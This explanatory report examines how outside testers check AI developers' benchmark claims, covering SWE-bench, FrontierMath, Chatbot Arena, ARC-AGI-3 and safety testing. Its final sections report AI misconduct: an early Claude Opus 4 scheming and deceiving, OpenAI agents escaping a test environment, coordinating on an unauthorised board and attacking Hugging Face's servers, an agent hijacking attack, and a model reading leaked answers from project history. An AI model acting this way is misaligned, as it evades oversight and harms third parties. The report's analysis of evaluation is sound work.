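Prompts could even reverse a ranking. Google advertised that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0%, ahead of GPT-4's 86.4%. This comparison could be unfair even if the 90.0% was accurate, because the two models were tested differently. Gemini reasoned through each question several times and gave the majority answer if enough of its attempts agreed, while GPT-4 was tested with the ordinary method, using five examples. With that method, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

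Wording matters less for current models on simple question-and-answer tests, according to Epoch AI. The harness still makes a large difference in coding tests.

### Harnesses in coding tests

The best-known example is OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software. The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general* reports that OpenAI claimed 48.9%, while the researcher Alejandro Cuadron found about 30%. With 500 tasks, that 19-point gap is about six standard errors.

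OpenAI had used a harness called Agentless, which gives the model very specific instructions for each task. Cuadron used OpenHands, which lets the model decide more of its approach. Cuadron argued that OpenHands was the accepted standard at the time and suspected that Agentless, which is more rigid, favours models that have memorised solutions. The experiment showed that o1 did much worse with more freedom, but it did not test Cuadron's suspicion or repeat the test that OpenAI had reported.

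A 2026 comparison by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, separates the effect of the harness from the accuracy of a developer's claim. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* covers a harder test with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. CAIS ran three OpenAI models with two harnesses: Terminus-2, which only lets the model type commands into a terminal, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. It ran two Anthropic models with Terminus-2 only.

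| Model | Reported by developer | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 37.4% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% | – |

The standard error of the difference between two scores on this test is about 2.6 points, so a gap of up to about five points is within measurement error. With the Terminus-2 harness, all three OpenAI models scored more than five points below OpenAI's claims, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 16 points below. A tester who used only that harness would have concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated. With Codex CLI, the gaps shrank to between 0.3 and 3.7 points, within measurement error.

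Terminus-2 did not cause the same problem for Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher than Anthropic had reported. Using the same harness for every model put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in this case. CAIS found that switching from Terminus-2 to Codex CLI raised GPT-5.4's score by 4 points and the older GPT-5's by 25.

The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models and a leading commercial product for finding out what the best models can do. To check a developer's figure, the tester needs to copy the developer's set-up and then try others to see how widely the result holds.

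### Re-runs that repeat the same mistake

Outsiders who re-run a test using the developer's set-up also reproduce any faults in it. The tasks in SWE-bench come from public software projects that have already fixed the bugs, so an agent with access to a project's later history can look up the answer. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that this apparently happened with IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones. An independent developer noticed that the test environment contained the later changes and that the model had read them. An outsider who repeated the test in the same environment would probably have confirmed the score.

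CAIS found the same weakness in the software it used for SWE-bench Pro, so it hid each project's history and blocked access to the code-sharing site GitHub. It warned that more capable models might find other ways to cheat.

Contamination, where a model has seen the test material during training, is even harder to catch with a re-run because it raises both the developer's score and the outsider's. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By September, three models from different developers had scored between 96% and 97% with the same harness, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Vals AI, an independent testing company, no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Outsiders can reproduce scores like these without showing that the models would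 repair unfamiliar software equally well.

### When the outside score is too low

Outside testers can also make mistakes that lower a score. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group made major changes in February 2026 to its harness, test environment and limits on how much text a model could process. When it retested the main models, their scores improved significantly. Anyone who had used the earlier results to accuse a developer of exaggeration might have been wrong.

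Testers also leave out different tasks. Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477. A model that scored 75% on those 477 would score 71.6% on all 500 if it failed the other 23. The effect is usually much smaller. For example, excluding Epoch AI's 16 tasks changes the score of GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, by only 0.1 points.

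For open-weight models, the choice of hosting company can matter more than either. Epoch AI ran several models on GPQA Diamond through different companies and kept everything else the same. The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts cut answers short or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Others returned errors when they were busy. Epoch AI normally tries to eliminate persistent errors before it publishes a score, but in this experiment it counted them as wrong answers.

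The hosts handled GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than older models. Outside testers are therefore most likely to underestimate an open-weight model just after its release, when interest in checking the developer's claims is greatest.

### Kimi's 21-point gap

One of the largest reported gaps is on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult expert-written questions. *What Is the Humanities Last Exam Benchmark*, a blog post by MindStudio, which sells access to AI models, says that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI claimed about 50% for its Kimi K2 model and that independent testers found 29.4%. The post suggests tuned prompts, selective reporting, extra computing time or contamination as possible causes, but does not name the testers or say whether the model could use tools in either run.

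Tools alone could explain the gap. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, which announces a later model in the series, gives separate results for runs with and without web search, web browsing and a code interpreter. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, lists the scores for the whole exam.

| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI's figures | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 31.5% | 51.8% |
| Questions with images | 21.3% | 39.8% |
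| Whole exam | 30.1% | 50.2% |

The "claimed" 50% matches Moonshot AI's score with tools, and the "independent" 29.4% is 0.7 points below its score without them, which is well within measurement error on 2,500 questions. MindStudio attributes the figures to Kimi K2, released in mid-2025, but they fit K2.5 so closely that the post probably confused the two models as well.

This case should therefore not count as a failed claim. If the 29.4% came from K2.5 without tools, it supports Moonshot AI's lower figure, and the testers never checked the higher one. The two figures also measure different abilities, since a model with a search engine can look up facts it would otherwise have to know, and might even find the exam's answers online. Moonshot AI blocked Hugging Face during the test for this reason, but Epoch AI warns that testers have to keep updating their blocklists because the web is so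 large.

Moonshot AI had disclosed the use of tools, but others left this out when they repeated the number. The same omission can still distort rankings, because the best models still score differently on the exam. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* is 61.4%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### DeepSeek V4 on different benchmarks

A developer can report accurate scores and still make its model look better than it is by choosing benchmarks on which the model does well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 in 2026. By the developer's figures, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

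CAISI used a different set of benchmarks, including some private ones, so it did not re-run DeepSeek's tests or show that any of DeepSeek's scores was wrong. V4 may have benefited from seeing public questions during training, or the two sets of benchmarks may have covered different skills. Other researchers can't fully check CAISI's result without the private questions. This matters because CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones.

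### Verdicts on individual scores

Outside re-runs confirmed the seven self-reported GPQA Diamond scores and the five on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's three SWE-bench Pro scores depend on Codex CLI, but programmers can use the same tool with OpenAI's models, so testing with it counts as ordinary use.

Cuadron's lower result for o1 narrows OpenAI's claim at most. OpenAI reported its score using Agentless, and Cuadron's result shows only that the score does not carry over to OpenHands. CAISI's tests also narrow DeepSeek's claim to match the best models of early 2026, which held on DeepSeek's benchmarks but not on CAISI's. The MMLU scores for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are untestable because outsiders never had access to the versions that OpenAI and Google tested.

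## FrontierMath, Chatbot Arena and ARC-AGI-3

Outsiders who test the same model in the same way as its developer usually get a similar score. In three well-known disputes, the high and low results both came from real tests, but the tests used different model versions, harnesses or computing budgets.

| Benchmark | Model | Publicised result | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | OpenAI's o3 | over 25% | about 10% |
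| Chatbot Arena | Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | 2nd place | 32nd place |
| ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |

The disputes also raised the question of what a company gains by paying for a benchmark or getting more practice on it than its rivals.

### o3's 25% on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original, very hard mathematics problems. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, its research chief Mark Chen said every model on the market scored below 2%. OpenAI was getting over 25% internally with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a news report republished by BusinessGhana. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses to answer questions.

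OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch AI 290. With those sample sizes, the gap between their results is about four standard errors, which is too large to be explained by chance.

One cause is that customers got a different version of o3. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that had tested the December version on its own benchmark, wrote that the public version was "a different model" tuned for chat and products, and that all its computing tiers were smaller than the December version. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had made o3 cheaper, faster and more useful in general, and that this might cause benchmark "disparities".

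The computing budgets probably differed too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more test-time compute or a more powerful harness, though Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs and could not be sure. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its own token limit tenfold, to a million tokens (fragments of words) per problem, because models increasingly ran out, so the limit for o3 was apparently about 100,000.

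Extra attempts and tools can greatly affect FrontierMath scores. A forum post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, notes that the smaller o3-mini solved 20% of the problems with eight tries and 32% when it could run Python code.

The change in problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If all 180 were still in the later set, the same model would have scored at least 45 out of 290, or 16%, even if it had failed every new problem. Both tests also used many faulty problems. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and allowed for 10%, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In June 2026 it released a new version that addressed errors in 42%, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

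OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's later figure, but the 25% score got the attention. Even Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician on FrontierMath, read too much into it and expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the forum post, o3-mini soon reached similar FrontierMath scores but was far below that standard.

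### OpenAI's ownership of the problems

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark on which it announced its record. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has both the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI can test any model on the problems and publish the results. But it needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors can't practise on them.

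The public learned about this arrangement in stages. Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement in December. It then disclosed the partnership, but explained OpenAI's ownership of the problems and access to them only in January 2025, after public criticism. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying for them, although the contract would have allowed Epoch AI to tell them this.

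OpenAI's staff had described FrontierMath as a "strongly held out" test, according to a comment by Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that drew attention to the funding. That phrase normally means that the developer hasn't seen the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. Only a verbal agreement barred it from training on them. Besiroglu mentioned a holdout set as an extra safeguard, but Glazer said at the time that it did not exist yet, according to a forum post in *bruce's Shortform*.

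Epoch AI then finished the holdout set. OpenAI receives the statements of these problems but not the solutions. This is weaker protection than NIST's hidden photographs, because a company with good mathematicians could work out some of the answers. By 2026 OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers, with solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, it had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20 completely, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

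If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions it has than on the rest. Epoch AI has published that comparison for two later models, the first in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and tier | OpenAI has the solutions | Only Epoch AI has them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

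In Tier 4, both models did much better on the held-out problems, the opposite of what cheating would produce. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points worse on the held-out problems, a difference Epoch AI found was not statistically significant. Those tiers had only 53 held-out problems, so a difference would have had to be about 15 points to be significant, and a modest advantage could easily go undetected.

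Branford and Kraft (*The Benchmark Trap*, 2026) argue that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". This is too strong for the later results, which outsiders can compare with scores on a holdout set. It is closer to the truth for December 2024, when there was no holdout set and few people knew that OpenAI had the answers. Even so, training on the problems would not explain why the released o3 scored so much lower on Epoch AI's test, because OpenAI had most of the answers to that test too.

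A company that keeps a promise not to train on the problems can still benefit from having access to them. It can test several versions of a model on them and release the one that does best, or adjust its harness until the score goes up.

The 25% claim is untestable. Chen said the score came from an internal version of o3 with a very large computing budget, and no outsider ever ran that version on FrontierMath. The same was true of the versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 behind their MMLU scores. Epoch AI's 10% doesn't overturn the claim, because it comes from a smaller model. It doesn't narrow the claim either, because no outsider has obtained 25% from o3 under any conditions. However, OpenAI sold a weaker model under the same name, so the 25% figure didn't show customers how well the model they got would perform.

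### Llama 4's two versions

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. If one model is rated d points above another, its expected share of the votes between them, excluding ties, is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 100-point lead gives an expected share of about 64%.

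Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025. Meta's announcement, which the programmer Willison reproduced, praised Maverick's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (Elo is an older rating system that Arena used at first). That score put the experimental version second. Malik (2025), in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*, pointed out that Meta had optimised it for conversation and that it was not the model people could download.

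Arena then added the public version, which ranked 32nd. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, the experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons in these contests, which suggests that Meta had tuned it to win votes.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to voters. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

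### How the best of 27 gets too high a score

Meta had also tested many other versions on Arena before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million contests and 243 models, and identified 27 private Meta variants in the month before Llama 4 came out, or 43 including Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had ten private variants between January and March. Arena let companies see the scores of their private variants and publish only the one they preferred.

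If Meta's 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be, on average, 2.0 standard errors above their true rating. The chance that at least one variant scored more than 1.96 standard errors too high would be 1 − 0.975^27, or about 50%, compared with 2.5% for a single variant.

A model's Chatbot Arena rating has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points after n votes, assuming evenly matched models and ignoring uncertainty about the opponents' ratings.

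| Votes for each variant | Standard error | Average excess of the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6.3 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

The excess shrinks as the published model receives new votes. If the best of 27 models had 3,000 votes before release and receives another 3,000 afterwards, the average excess in its combined score falls from 13 points to about 6. But newspapers and customers focus mainly on a model's rank on the day of its release, when its score depends mostly on the votes cast before then.

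Real variants also differ in quality, so picking the best one is partly legitimate. If their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points and each score has a standard error of 11, the top-scoring variant will score about 46 points above the average variant. About 35 of those points reflect a real advantage with voters, and the other 11 are luck.

Choosing the variant with the luckiest score can't account for most of Maverick's fall. Singh and colleagues entered two copies of one of their own models, which scored 17 points apart, with four other models ranked between them. If models are spaced that closely, a score inflated by 22 points would raise a model about five places, not the 30 that Maverick fell. The special tuning probably accounts for most of the fall. Nobody outside Arena and Meta knows how the 27 variants scored, so it isn't clear how much Meta gained by choosing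 among them.

### Arena's reply to the audit

Several of the paper's authors, including its first author, work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. The paper discloses that they began the study after noticing that Arena showed users a Cohere model less often than its rivals' models. Their evidence still deserves attention, but Arena disputed much of it in a published response.

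Two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069 on Chatbot Arena, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Arena replied that the margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is right, and it supports the experiment's point that a company can benefit from this noise by entering several copies and keeping the best score.

Arena had a stronger case against the paper's simulation. Singh and colleagues write in one place that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Both figures depend on how widely the simulated variants differ, and Arena called the chosen spread arbitrary. Arena calculated that a company gains about 11 points by testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14 points for 50 equally good variants, so Arena's estimate is plausible for luck alone.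 The estimate leaves out the gain from finding the variant that voters actually prefer.

The two sides also disagreed about whether every company had the same opportunity to test models privately. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that Arena had told only some companies about the option. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that anyone could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that companies may test multiple variants, which suggests the existing policy was unclear on this point.

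Private testing also gives companies the prompts that visitors send to their models. In the Cohere team's own trial, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models from many developers together received 29.7%.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment on how much a model gains from training on Chatbot Arena data. The model won 23.5% of contests on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, when trained without Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture. Arena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts and that a language model, rather than people, judges the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the same training would double a model's success on Arena itself, but it does suggest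 that a company can learn what Arena's visitors ask for and train its models accordingly.

### Arena's new rules

In its response, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until it had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, any score from before a model's release now counts as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes, however many variants the company tested.

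The rules also address what Meta did. Only models that are publicly available or due for release within two weeks can appear in the ranking. A company with an unreleased model in the ranking must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

Singh and colleagues also demanded that Arena limit private variants, for example to three at a time, and publish every score permanently. Arena has adopted neither demand. Companies may still test as many variants as Arena can handle, see the results privately and withdraw any they don't like. NIST, by contrast, limits how often developers can enter its face recognition tests and doesn't let them withdraw a bad result. Fresh votes remove the part of a selected score that was due to luck, but the public still can't see how many worse variants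 a company discarded.

Independent testing narrowed Meta's claim about Maverick to the experimental version, which earned its score of 1,417 from the votes of Arena visitors. Meta's announcement called that version experimental, but Meta used the score to promote the model that people could download, which voters liked much less.

### Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games to measure how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. According to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out.

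On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and the score that spread was 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that figure and a much lower one, 62.7%. The foundation measured both itself, using two harnesses:

- The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. To remember something later in the game, a model has to include it in its notes.
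- The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that they still fit.

The foundation ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
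|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Memory affected Astra's score more than effort did. With the memory adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest effort setting, 34 percentage points above its best result in the standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort setting, probably because Astra didn't have to work out the same things again.

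Each score comes from a single run, so small differences in the table mean little. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it doesn't average several runs. The same policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, and all 12 runs in the table exceeded that cap.

People can reasonably disagree about which harness is fairer. A human player remembers earlier moves and the reasons for them, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage. But the standard harness is the same for all companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

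The figure was most misleading in comparisons with older models. Many outlets, including TNW by its own account in its launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still far above Sol, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, completed all the levels in a harness built by Nvidia, so a near-perfect result was not unique to Astra.

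### OpenAI's changing figures

OpenAI changed several of Astra's published results around the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement. The first copy is from 2.23 pm on 3 September, and the second set of figures is from shortly after 5 pm. The last column shows the figures when Forlini's article appeared the next day.

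| | First copy | Later that day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (hacking), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Some of these changes amount to only a few answers. The corrected version of Tier 4 has 41 private problems, each worth 2.4 points, and the three scores for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 are consistent with 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI usually takes its rivals' scores from published leaderboards, so it may not have run those tests itself. The changes did not all favour OpenAI, which also raised two Anthropic scores on a medical benchmark. Astra's score of 97.6% on Tier 4 did not change.

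Before the launch, OpenAI sent journalists a draft that gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published announcement gave 99.99%. The first number equals ARC Prize's adapter result at maximum effort, and the second is close to its result at high effort, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the best of the six runs. This matches a disclaimer in the announcement that scores are "the maximum at any effort". The best run was less than two points above the six-run average of 98.3%. ARC Prize published the high-effort result as 99.9%, which doesn't support the extra digit in OpenAI's figure.

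OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said its corrections were meant to give the "best estimate of available model performance". Scores on most benchmarks do vary in this way, but it is harder to accept that the corrections gave a best estimate, because the highest of several scores is not one. OpenAI also acknowledged that the 11.5% for Sol on ExploitBench came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and it was considering a return to 5.5%.

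Anka Reuel, a co-author of *Evaluation Cards*, and Mike Hardy, both researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions to get a higher score. They pointed out that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra didn't give the number of questions in its hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the change from 4.2% to 2% and back was noise. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on evaluation, was not surprised by last-minute changes but wanted companies to explain what had changed whenever they revise a score, which OpenAI had not done in its announcement.

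### What ARC Prize verified

ARC Prize's results cover only ARC-AGI-3, not the other figures in the announcement. It used unpublished tasks, which it calls "semi-private" because it had to send them to OpenAI's servers. It requires companies not to retain any of the data but accepts that some tasks may leak over time, so it monitors the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks and replaces the benchmark about once a year.

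According to ARC Prize, five AI companies were also sponsoring the development of ARC-AGI-3. Unlike OpenAI with FrontierMath, they don't own the tasks. Under the foundation's policy, sponsors get no privileged access to unpublished tasks and can't delay or edit results, and the foundation names its donors. An academic panel reviews the foundation's methods, but not each result.

The foundation also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for puzzle skill. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most problems outside a test, and ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". TNW reported that Astra scored 61 at launch on Artificial Analysis' broader index, the same as the model it replaced.

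OpenAI's 99.9% claim is confirmed, because an outside organisation measured that score on tasks OpenAI did not control. The adapter counts as ordinary use, like Codex CLI in the SWE-bench Pro comparison, because OpenAI documents its features for customers and any developer can use them. The benchmark's own standard harness, in which Astra scored only 62.7%, exists to compare different companies' models on equal terms. Customers have no reason to use Astra that way, so the lower score is not enough to call the claim narrowed.

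## Testing and disclosure rules for the most capable models

ARC Prize could check Astra's score because OpenAI gave it access to the model and the games were harmless. Claims about safety are harder to check. An outsider testing whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon has to ask it dangerous questions, which the developer may block, and the results may be too dangerous to publish.

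### Who tests the models

When a company releases a leading model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model and the company's own tests. Test methods can change from one card to the next. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Anthropic averaged scores over 25 runs for Claude Opus 4.6 and five for Opus 4.7.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Developers wrote little about bias and environmental impact, and less than in earlier years. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly, but only developers can say where their training data came from or what the training cost.

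Some developers also invite outside evaluators to test a model before release. Two of the best known are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures what models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that the public can rarely see the terms of these arrangements and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

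Governments have their own testers, mainly CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI said that developers often supply model versions with reduced or no safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Meta had still not signed in late June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, although Tom's Hardware had written that every major American laboratory was now taking part.

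### When a low score suits the developer

Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but on tests for dangerous abilities they have an incentive to score low, because a low score lets them release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions. They can get a low score without cheating if they give up too early on drawing out the model's dangerous abilities.

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no successes and might conclude that the model can't do it, while a criminal can keep trying for as long as the account stays open. If the tester makes 100 attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to 0.6%.

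The harness matters just as much. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 98.0% in one with better memory. If the benchmark had measured hacking skill, a developer could have truthfully reported the lower score and led readers to badly underestimate the danger. An outside safety tester therefore has to look for the highest score the model can reach, whereas someone checking an advertised benchmark score mainly has to worry that it is too high.

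A company can also gain from exaggerating its model's dangers, because a model described as too dangerous to release sounds impressive.

### What outside safety tests have found

In September 2025 CAISI announced that, working with the British institute, it had found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies had made improvements. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user, and built an attack that took control about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. Security researchers normally wait for a fix before they publish, so the delay in publishing was reasonable.

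Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because of how often it schemed and deceived. Anthropic said it had since fixed a fault in that version. The company deserves credit for publishing the advice, but the evidence that the released model behaved better came mainly from Anthropic's own tests.

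In August 2025, METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by speeding up AI research, copying itself without permission or sabotaging its developer's work. The test was only partly independent in the sense used here, because METR relied on some information from OpenAI and, as METR disclosed, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication.

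Outsiders have also investigated a real incident, in which OpenAI models escaped their test environment during internal testing in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI asked METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, to examine the incident. From about 1,300 transcripts, they found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report.

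This summary comes from *Complaint* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, an American non-profit suing the government for records about AI testing. Protect Democracy cites the two reports as proof that detailed findings can be published within about six weeks. The reports do show this, but METR and Redwood saw the transcripts only because OpenAI invited them.

### Why outsiders could not fully test Claude Fable 5

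In June 2026 several testing organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, a model that anyone could use. Fable was a version of Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos 5 with added safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, automated classifiers screened every request for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering, and a flagged request never reached Fable.

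In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Most testers used Anthropic's programming interface, where a flagged request produced a refusal. Testers could then count the refusal as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8.

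| Tester | Obstacle | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of tasks | 64.9 on its main index, with Opus's answers included |
| Vals AI | Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions | two sets of scores, with and without Opus's answers |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | Fable refused about 35% of tasks | 22.8% on tasks it did alone, 22.0% on all tasks |
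| ARC Prize | Anthropic would keep the questions for 30 days | none |

Opus's help made little difference to Fable's score on Vals AI's overall index, which was 75.14% with it and 74.92% without it. But on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable's score fell from 93.18% with help to 55.56% without it, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

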